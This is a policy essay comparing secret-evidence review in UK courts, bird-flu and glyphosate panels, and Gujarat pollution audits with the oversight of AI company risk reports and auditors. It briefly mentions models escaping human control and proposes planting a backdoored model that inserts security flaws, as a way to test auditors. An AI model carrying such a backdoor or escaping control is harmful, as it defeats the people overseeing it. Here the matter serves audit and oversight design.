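Ministers made 49 of the 51 applications in the two most recent years. Judges rarely refuse them, which Ouseley took as a sign that the government applies only in suitable cases. But refusals would also be rare if judges were too deferential. The figures also don't show how often a special advocate changed the result, which would be the best measure of whether the system works.

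The list does show how slow such cases can be. In January 2016 the police in Northern Ireland applied for a closed procedure in two people's claims for wrongful arrest. The court dismissed the claims in 2025, more than nine years later.

Outsiders can correct even such limited records. In *Closed Material Proceedings Under the Justice and Security Act*, McNamara, Lock and Hamzi (2014) compared the first annual report with public information and found inconsistencies. More material then emerged, and the ministry said their work would inform its later reports.

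### An advocate and a judge for AI

A special advocate must look for the best argument against the government, even when convinced that the government is right. An AI evaluator usually aims for a balanced conclusion. METR told readers that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence about its research, but it was nobody's job to argue that this evidence supported a more alarming conclusion. A conscientious evaluator may well think of that argument but may drop it as unlikely, in which case the public never hears it.

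The judge makes an even larger difference. If the same rules applied to a company's risk report, the company would have to justify each redaction to an independent judge while an advocate argued against it. If the company lost, it could either publish a gist of the evidence or keep the evidence secret and stop citing it as proof that its model was safe. Objections would then have some prospect of success, which Pettit thought every challenge needs. METR and Transluce currently have no independent judge to whom they can appeal against a redaction.

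The 2013 Act also protects less than AI companies do, because it covers only material whose disclosure would damage national security. A list of prompts that help someone make a weapon would probably qualify, but a cheaper way to train a model would not qualify merely because rivals could profit from it. In commercial cases, English judges often protect trade secrets with a *confidentiality ring*, which lets named people on the other side read the documents if they promise not to share them. A similar arrangement would serve the British MPs who asked Anthropic about its redactions better than full publication or a refusal.

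AI evaluators are freer than special advocates in one way, since most can publish their conclusions under their own names. A special advocate who thinks the judge has made a serious mistake may be unable to tell the client why he lost.

Special advocates have pressed harder over their terms than Transluce has, even though a member of the government appoints them. They stopped taking cases, which they could do because they had other work and the government could not quickly replace them. Transluce staff signed the open letter of September 2026 that demanded employee-level access, but two months later Transluce accepted much less from OpenAI. Refusing work can also harm other people, since it may leave a claimant with a less experienced advocate or a model with no outside examination.

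The comparison breaks down because a special advocate acts for one person, while an advocate for the public would act for many people who want different things. The man who lost his passport wants it back, so his advocate knows what to argue for. But a cancer patient may want a company to release an AI model that speeds up medical research, while the manager of the patient's hospital may want a delay because the model is also good at hacking. The public's advocate would have to choose between them, with no more right to do so than the company has.

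One solution is to give the advocate a narrower task, such as arguing that the risk is greater than the company believes. The advocate doesn't need a client to do this, and the company can argue the other side. Someone else would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Without any new law, evaluators could copy the special advocate's practice of talking with the client before seeing the secret evidence. Before opening a company's files, an evaluator could announce the subject of the review and invite questions from hospitals, scientists and anyone else with a stake in it. The evaluator could not leak anything from the files at that point, having not yet read them.

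The company could then publish a gist of its main assumptions. Suppose its private assessment assumes that firms selling synthetic DNA refuse suspicious orders. The evaluator may have no reason to doubt this, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from asking around. A laboratory manager who knows of a supplier that never checks its customers could correct the mistake in one email, but only if somebody has told her what the company assumes.

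## Two expert panels that judged unpublished science: bird flu and glyphosate

In 2011 an American expert panel advised two journals to leave the methods out of two bird flu papers because terrorists might use them. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority refused to release the methods of a set of studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. It was protecting commercial secrets, because publication might lose money for the companies that owned the studies. Other scientists need the methods to judge a study, so both decisions left the public relying on an expert panel.

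### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed nearly 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between mammals. Until then nobody had been sure that H5N1 could do this. Health officials needed to know about the finding, but the details might also help somebody plan an attack.

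The American government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, before the journals *Science* and *Nature* published them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the research, also organised the board's meetings.

The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011). The advice was not binding, but the government accepted it and began working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals had agreed in principle, but only if such a system existed.

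The system would have made flu researchers and health officials in many countries cleared readers, but the government could not make it work. Ken Berns, a board member, explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert, pointed out that the system would have achieved little anyway, because many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

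### A different answer in Geneva

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 experts in Geneva to discuss the same papers. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reports that they decided publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than publishing parts of them sooner. The journals could publish everything once experts had explained the work to the public and reviewed its safety again. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that two participants did not support full publication. They were Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the part of NIH that had funded the research.

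Most of the 22 were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The NSABB, as Keim later told senators, was outside the small field of influenza research. Flu researchers probably understand best how health officials would use such findings, but they also have the most to lose if governments begin to censor flu papers. The choice of experts may therefore have largely determined the result. The panels also differed in their evidence, because the Geneva group heard confidential new data about how the virus was changing in the wild.

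Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that what counts as safe enough is "a values question for society", not one for experts with a stake in the answer. He feared that the WHO would try to educate people out of their concerns. His objection resembles Lafont's and also applies to the American board.

### The vote in March

The American government then asked the NSABB to consider revised versions of the papers. The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members discussed the work with both researchers, considered unpublished data about the virus and received a classified security briefing. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

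The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future. They also thought that the findings could improve the search for dangerous strains and that withholding them could damage international cooperation against flu. The minority thought that someone with bad intentions could use Fouchier's paper directly, and doubted that it would help existing surveillance much.

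The board printed both sets of reasons, so outsiders could see exactly what its members disagreed about. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave readers no comparable account of what any doubters on the team thought. The journals published the full papers in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

### A complaint about the agenda

Michael Osterholm, the director of a centre for infectious disease policy, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper. In April he sent a letter criticising the meeting to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, and somebody leaked it. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) quotes his charge that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had been looking for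 a way out of an awkward dispute, and did not suggest a sinister motive. Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, written for *Nature*, gives a similar account of the letter.

Patterson rejected the charge point by point on 25 April (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). Keim answered questions about it in the Senate the next day (transcript in Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

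| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply | Keim's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| The experts who spoke had a stake in the result | The board's own members are experts, chosen to give impartial advice | The witness list was biased, but members were used to questioning other scientists' work |
| NIH did not invite the disinterested experts he had recommended | NIH received no names from him, and no comments on the draft agenda | Six hours left no time to hear everyone |
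| Nobody from front-line surveillance spoke | An American agriculture official and a WHO official represented that work | One speaker discussed surveillance, but he had worked with both research teams |
| The security briefing was incomplete and "useless" | Several agencies gave it, and many members found it helpful | Members had to take it largely on faith |

Osterholm's and Patterson's accounts conflict on whether he suggested other experts. But both accepted that NIH had drawn up the agenda, and NIH had also funded the research under review. That does not prove bias, since Fauci's institute had funded both papers and he had still declined in Geneva to support publishing them in full.

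Keim thought the board had coped well with the biased witnesses. Members questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. They knew he wanted to publish, and they had spent their careers looking for weaknesses in other people's experiments.

They had no such defence against the intelligence officials, who told them that publishing carried little risk and not publishing would have serious political consequences. The evidence for these claims was too secret for the board to see. Keim said the board was perhaps "a little bit naive" in this setting, and thought the briefing had greatly affected members' decisions. Fauci told the same hearing that he trusted the director of national intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know.

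### Steering a panel through its briefing

Rules about conflicts of interest would not have prevented any of this, because officials may get the answer they want by choosing what a panel hears, even if every member is honest, expert and free of financial ties. A panel can partly protect itself when it knows what is missing, for example by asking for other speakers if everyone on the list is a flu researcher. It can't do this when the missing item is an intelligence report that nobody has told the members about.

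Officials can also steer a panel by limiting its options. In December the board wanted to publish the conclusions and give the details only to vetted experts. According to Maher, officials had in effect removed this option by March, leaving members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) gives a milder account, in which officials said they had not yet found a workable system but were still looking. Either way, some of the 12 who voted to publish Fouchier's paper may have preferred restricted access but thought complete suppression was worse than full publication.

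The classified briefing also mixed security secrets with diplomatic ones. Keim told senators that the political consequences concerned fragile international agreements on flu research. Diplomats may have good reasons to discuss such agreements privately, but revealing that a foreign government would be offended would not help anyone make a weapon. People in countries with bird flu may well have had views on how much that offense mattered, but they could not offer them because the briefing was classified.

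The briefing was probably not the only reason for the reversal. The researchers had revised their papers and clarified that the altered viruses were less deadly than many people believed. The government had also just announced a new policy for identifying risky research earlier. Six members still voted against Fouchier's paper after attending the same meeting, so any steering did not sway the whole panel.

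Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against that paper, later proposed replacing the board with a commission that would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings, and set its own agenda (Ehrlich, 2014, *H5N1*). Any agency that had funded a piece of research would have only a limited part in discussing it. The NSABB had much less freedom. Keim told the senators, to laughter, "We do whatever the Administration asks us to do."

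Ehrlich also thought secrecy had harmed the board itself. Leaks and ill-informed commentary damaged its credibility, and members could not correct them without breaking confidentiality.

AI companies can steer evaluators in the same way, since they supply most of the documents and often choose which employees an evaluator may meet. Transluce plans to report which of its requests OpenAI refused. This should reveal some of the steering, but not any documents that Transluce didn't know to request.

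In November 2012 the board proposed four criteria for identifying flu studies that might need restricted publication: the study makes a virus considerably more dangerous, the harm could come soon, vaccines and other defences are inadequate, and a wrongdoer would need little further information or skill. The board acknowledged that applying such criteria takes "informed but subjective judgments". But people can debate the criteria without reading any secret papers, as Thompson's condition for tolerable secrecy requires.

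### Two verdicts on a weedkiller

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is one of the most widely used weedkillers in the European Union. In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. This mattered a great deal to the manufacturers because EU law generally forbids approving a pesticide that regulators have classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen.

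IARC uses only publicly available evidence. EFSA also used studies that manufacturers had submitted to support their application, many of them unpublished, and gave this as one reason the two agencies reached different results. The EU General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019) records that both sides in a later lawsuit attributed the disagreement to these unpublished studies.

The two bodies were also answering different questions. IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at all, and does not estimate how likely this is at the doses people encounter. A regulator must also decide whether normal use is safe. IARC had considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which combine glyphosate with other chemicals, while EFSA's conclusion mainly concerned glyphosate itself.

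These differences explain only part of the conflict. EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, not just that normal use was safe. IARC had also assessed hazard, so the two conclusions come close to contradicting each other. An outsider who wanted to know which body was right needed to read the studies.

### What the judges decided

In March 2016 four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the studies. That December it gave them the raw data and tables of results from 75 unpublished studies, but withheld the methods and the discussion of the results. EFSA argued that scientists could check its work from the numbers, and that releasing the rest might seriously harm the companies that had invested in the research. It also refused to name the national experts who took part in its assessment or release their declarations of interests.

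Results can mislead when read without the methods. Suppose a table shows kidney tumours in four of 50 rats fed a high dose of glyphosate and in none of the 50 rats fed no glyphosate. A reader would want to know whether the laboratory had examined both groups equally carefully and whether one group had lived longer, since old rats develop more tumours. The methods section normally gives this information.

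On 7 March 2019 the General Court annulled EFSA's refusal to give access to the 12 studies that the politicians considered most important. In a separate case the same day, it ruled for Anthony Tweedale, who had asked for two toxicity studies. EFSA had used them to set glyphosate's *acceptable daily intake*, the amount a person can safely consume every day for life, according to a summary of both cases on the European Ombudsman's website (2019).

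EFSA would normally have had to weigh the companies' interests against the public's, but one rule presumes that the public interest prevails over commercial interests if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* explains that both rulings rest on this presumption. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment when they use it, and the judges held that the rule also covers studies of its effects on health, because the public must be able to check whether an authority assessed those effects correctly. EFSA therefore could not refuse access on commercial grounds, however much money was at stake.

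EFSA objected that the studies did not concern real emissions because the rats and mice had received much higher doses than people do. The judges replied that, if so, EFSA would have cleared glyphosate using data unrelated to human exposure. They also rejected as irrelevant EFSA's argument that outsiders could check the assessment from documents already published.

The rulings would be much less help to someone seeking an AI company's test records. A chatbot's answers would be hard to class as emissions into the environment, so the ordinary weighing of interests would apply to commercial secrets that the Commission holds under the AI Act. Even for emissions, the presumption does not override the separate exception for public security.

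The rulings also came late. The politicians had waited almost three years for them, and 15 months had passed since the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for five years.

### Eight disputed tumour findings

The partial release in 2016 allowed some outside scrutiny. Christopher Portier, an American scientist who had advised IARC's review of glyphosate, reanalysed the tumour data from the industry studies. In May 2017 he wrote to Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, that he had found eight significant increases in tumours that the European agencies had not reported in their assessments. Portier had an interest in the outcome, because he was also a paid expert for lawyers suing Monsanto on behalf of people with cancer.

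EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency, which had also decided against classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, stood by their conclusions. They replied that a statistically significant result is not enough by itself. Their experts also consider whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, whether similar studies find the same thing, and how often the tumours occur in untreated animals.

This reply has some force, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 12 studies each compare 20 kinds of tumour, separately in males and females, which makes 480 comparisons. Scientists often call a result significant if chance alone would produce it no more than one time in 20. A harmless chemical could then produce about 24 significant results, roughly half of them increases. Eight increases would therefore mean little unless they formed a pattern, such as the same tumour appearing in study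 after study. In a longer analysis published in 2020, Portier argued that there was such a pattern.

Portier did not persuade the regulators, and the EU renewed glyphosate's approval again in 2023, for ten years. But the agencies had to answer a specific objection in public, and other statisticians could judge the answer. Portier's financial interest also mattered less than a cleared reviewer's would have, because anyone who distrusted him could repeat his calculations. By contrast, the six NSABB members who voted against Fouchier's paper could not show the evidence before the vote to an outside specialist who might have strengthened their case or found a mistake in it.

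### Publication by default

More than a million Europeans signed a petition asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies. The Commission refused the ban but proposed a transparency law. This became Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021 to pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses.

EFSA now publishes the studies that support an application early in its assessment, so that outsiders can comment before it reaches a conclusion. A company that wants to keep something confidential must identify the passage and show that publishing it could do significant harm. The law lists the kinds of information that may qualify, such as details of a manufacturing process. Even if information qualifies, EFSA can publish it when it underlies the agency's conclusions about foreseeable effects on health.

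Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of a study before it begins, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. In 2023, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, two researchers in Sweden, reported on 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain, all of which companies had submitted to American regulators. The companies had not disclosed nine of them to the European authorities, so publishing everything EFSA received would not have revealed those nine.

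It is harder to tell how much the regulation has improved decisions. The duty to notify does not cover studies commissioned before March 2021, and regulators will rely on many of those for years. Cases in which an outsider's comment led EFSA to change a conclusion would be better evidence than a count of published documents.

### Reading a secret and using it

Pesticide companies can tolerate this much openness partly because EU law restricts how rivals use published safety studies. A rival may read a study, but for a limited period it generally needs the owner's consent to rely on that study when seeking approval for its own product. The public can therefore check the science while the company keeps much of the value of its investment.

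No such rule could make it safe to publish the details of a dangerous virus, because someone planning an attack would not apply for approval first. If a regulator wrongly publishes a commercial secret, the owner loses money and might receive compensation, but nobody can take back instructions for causing a pandemic once a journal has published them. A closed panel is therefore much easier to justify for hazard information than for commercial secrets, though it should be able to choose its own witnesses and publish its members' disagreements.

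The pesticide rule would also fail to protect Anthropic's methods of speeding up research, because a rival could copy them without a regulator's approval. But companies also withhold material that a rival could hardly use, such as individual answers to a staff survey. For such material, an AI company could reasonably have to justify each passage it wants to withhold, as a pesticide maker does.

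## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: an audit experiment in India and the new American laws

Pesticide makers must now justify what they withhold from the public, but they still choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. AI companies likewise choose most of the outsiders who review their models, and sometimes pay them. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues tested what happens to pollution audits when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

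### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Under a 1996 order from Gujarat's High Court, many of the state's more polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the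 measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a four-part treatment, and the other 240 kept hiring auditors as before.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees, it covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
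3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest signs of false reporting were in the readings for particles in smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at a sample of these plants, and only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

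The repeat readings did not bunch below the limit. They would have if the bunching in the original readings had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply or officials setting the limit where most plants could meet it.

Across all pollutants, auditors the plants had hired falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of smoke readings in the treatment group still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

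Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves this figure, because a few extremely dirty plants affect it. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator was lenient with plants slightly over the limit but often threatened to close those that exceeded it tenfold, or cut off their electricity. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior because the regulator was likely to act on them.

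### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show that random assignment, or any other single part, caused the fall in false reports.

Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which hints that the pay rule mattered. But every treatment plant got the rule at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. Auditors whose readings had recently been repeated also became more accurate at plants outside the treatment group, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

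Duflo and colleagues think the reform's four parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting customers. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to skip the measurements. A legislature that copies only one part therefore can't count on getting the same results.

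### Smoke and catastrophe

The experiment is limited as a guide to AI mainly because a second inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, while a judgment about catastrophic risk often has no agreed measure to check it against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field.

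Ten years without a catastrophe would also do little to show which of two auditors had estimated the risk correctly. Suppose one puts the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1%, and the other puts it at 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely if the first auditor is right and about 60% likely if the second is.

It is therefore hard to pay auditors for accuracy on such judgments. The only benchmark might be a second auditor's opinion, and paying auditors to agree would penalize anyone who noticed a danger the others missed.

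Many other parts of an AI audit are closer to a smoke reading. A second team can rerun a test of a model's safeguards, check whether a monitoring system was working in a particular week, or recount the replies to a staff survey. METR did something like this when it found the miscounted reply in Anthropic's survey. An authority could order that a random sample of such checks be repeated, without waiting for scientists to agree on how to measure catastrophic risk.

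A supervisor could also test auditors by planting a fault. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests hiding tests in evaluators' routine work, so that they do not know which cases are real. The supervisor might arrange for a developer to train a model to insert a security flaw whenever it writes a certain kind of program, then see whether the auditor reports it. This would reveal a careless or timid auditor, though one who is good at finding planted faults may still misjudge how much risk is acceptable.

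Publishing results would allow a cheaper check. Anyone who had seen all the Gujarat reports together could have noticed the suspicious cluster of results below the limit. A single figure just under a threshold, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic, proves nothing. But if every developer published its figures, outsiders could look for a similar cluster.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

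The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each company must publish and follow a *framework*, its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's safety requirements, including these.

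The developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent and have experience working with AI safety specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether this restriction would rule out a firm like Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an evaluator although the two have a joint business group.

The developer also pays, but it may not make the fee depend on the results. This rules out the most direct form of pressure, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. If a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of keeping the client each year and a strict one has a 50% chance, the lenient auditor can expect to do ten audits in total and the strict one two.

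Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules, explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Readers should therefore often be able to tell whether a redaction hides hazard information or a trade secret. The summaries under the EU's code of practice do not show this.

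State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. The developer must give the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to it on request, but with the same kinds of redaction as the public version. The audit section gives officials no right to an unredacted copy, though lawmakers evidently thought officials might obtain one, since another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

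The auditor's own access is much better. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But the developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no notes, which would make a detailed report harder to write. Still, the Illinois law requires a large developer to bring in an outside auditor, although the developer can choose a different one the following year.

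The attorney general would learn of a possible breach of the law through a report of a serious departure from the framework, much as Gujarat's regulator learned from honestly reported smoke readings which plants to pursue. But an AI company that fails its audit can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas a Gujarat plant could not raise the legal limit on smoke. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the law's audit section does not require the company to adopt them or explain why it won't.

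### Licences in California, Connecticut and Congress

Other American lawmakers have focused on who may act as a reviewer. They have chosen to use *independent verification organizations*, expert bodies that a public authority approves to assess AI systems.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organisations qualify to assess AI companies. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary for developers and says the organisations must have expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. A company that wants an assessment can presumably choose and pay one of the approved organisations. If it never asks for an assessment, it has no results to publish or withhold. A companion law, AB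 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026, HB 5222, that sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection selects up to five organisations to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This benefit encourages companies to take part, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient organisation if they can choose which one assesses them.

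The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than any of the state laws. It would require the largest developers to get an assessment every six months from an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department, to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. CAISI would develop standards for these assessments. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if Congress passes one with audits at least as strict.

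Kalkar and colleagues compare these measures on features such as who approves the reviewers and which risks they cover, but do not list who pays the reviewers or what they must publish. Those terms could decide whether the licences achieve anything. The auditors who reported false readings in Gujarat were all licensed. The American credit rating agencies that gave top marks to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were in effect licensed too, since the government had designated them. But the banks paid them, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. The federal bill would avoid this weakness only if someone other than the developer picked the licensed organisation.

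Licensing also exposes auditors to pressure from the government. An administration that told CAISI to stop publishing its findings might also threaten the licence of an auditor who embarrassed a favoured company. A June discussion draft of a separate federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would protect careless auditors as well as honest ones whom an angry company wanted to sue.

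### Taking the choice away from the company

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to make companies pay for reviews without letting them control the reviewer. The scheme would work as follows.

1. A designation body decides which organisations qualify and inspects samples of their work.
2. The law obliges AI companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified organisations to bid for each review. Every bidder submits a plan stating what it would test and what evidence it would need.
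4. A committee with conflict-of-interest rules oversees the choice among the technically adequate plans. The company may object that a bidder has a conflict or lacks a skill, but it can't pick the winner.
5. The administrator pays as the reviewer completes each stage, whatever the findings.
6. Part of the fund is set aside for repeating tests, and neither the company nor the original reviewer can veto a repeat.

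American law already includes parts of this arrangement. Drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials, and listed companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors.

Under the scheme, an independent arbitrator also makes a binding decision if a company refuses to hand over evidence. A reviewer who still lacks what they need can report that the evidence provided was insufficient, so a company cannot pass by withholding documents.

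Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, and all four belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so their field would gain from a compulsory fund. The Gujarat results still support the basic idea. The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors were assigned by lottery, while a committee has discretion, and companies or politicians could try to influence its members. The administrator could reduce this risk by choosing by lottery among the plans the committee finds adequate.

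| System | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The regulator, though seldom | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's treatment group | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody named in the audit section | The developer; the public and officials get a redacted copy |
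| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | The fund administrator | A compulsory fund | The designation body, with money for repeat tests | The company and the designation body; the public gets a short statement |

The proposal's publication rules are weaker than those in the Illinois law. The public would receive a formal statement of what the reviewer examined, the overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings pooled from many reviews. A biologist who suspected that a reviewer had used the wrong test would learn less from this than from a redacted report. A legislature could combine the two approaches, taking its payment rules from the proposal and its publication rules from Illinois.

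### How much an audit can promise

Even an independent auditor may know too little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much confidence every audit can support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

At the first level, auditors mainly examine a particular system and depend heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation, including those from models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as the minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

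An audit at the first level is like a pollution audit in which the inspector reads the plant's own logbook. Random assignment would remove the inspector's reason to lie about the logbook, but would not reveal whether the plant had falsified it. The Illinois audit section calls for auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices but does not specify a level of audit. In 2028, two companies could both publish clean reports, one based on weeks of testing and the other mostly on documents and interviews. Readers would have to tell them apart from the description of the methods.

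Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, so a yearly audit could leave several models unexamined until the next audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

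### Too few auditors for a lottery

One objection to assigning auditors at random is that hardly anyone has the skill to audit the most advanced AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its experiment. By comparison, choosing at random among three or four AI evaluators might seem pointless, and it could send a biological weapons specialist to examine a company's cybersecurity.

A lottery can help even in a small pool. Suppose two of five qualified organisations are lenient. A company that chooses its own auditor can hire a lenient one every year. If the auditor is instead drawn at random each year, the chance of getting a lenient one is 40% in any given year and about 6% three years in a row. Matching auditors to subjects would shrink the pool for each job, and if only one organisation can do the work, a lottery changes nothing. Joint teams, favoured by Brundage and colleagues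 and by Kalkar and colleagues, would let an organisation that lacks one skill bring in a specialist.

The Gujarat results also suggest that a shortage of good auditors is no reason to delay changing how they are paid. The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them. Better terms may also attract newcomers, since more auditors volunteered for the experiment than it needed.

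Changing auditors often would duplicate work, however. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on a single assessment, and a new team would have to learn much of the same background. Each change would also expose the company's secrets to another group of outsiders. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. A non-renewable three-year term would reduce the duplicated work and still leave the auditor nothing to gain from pleasing the company.

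Some of the work does not require rare skills. An experienced financial or security auditor could determine whether a company followed its own framework, kept its monitoring system running and reported its test results accurately. A public authority could draw such auditors from a much larger pool and save the few AI specialists for questions that only they can answer.

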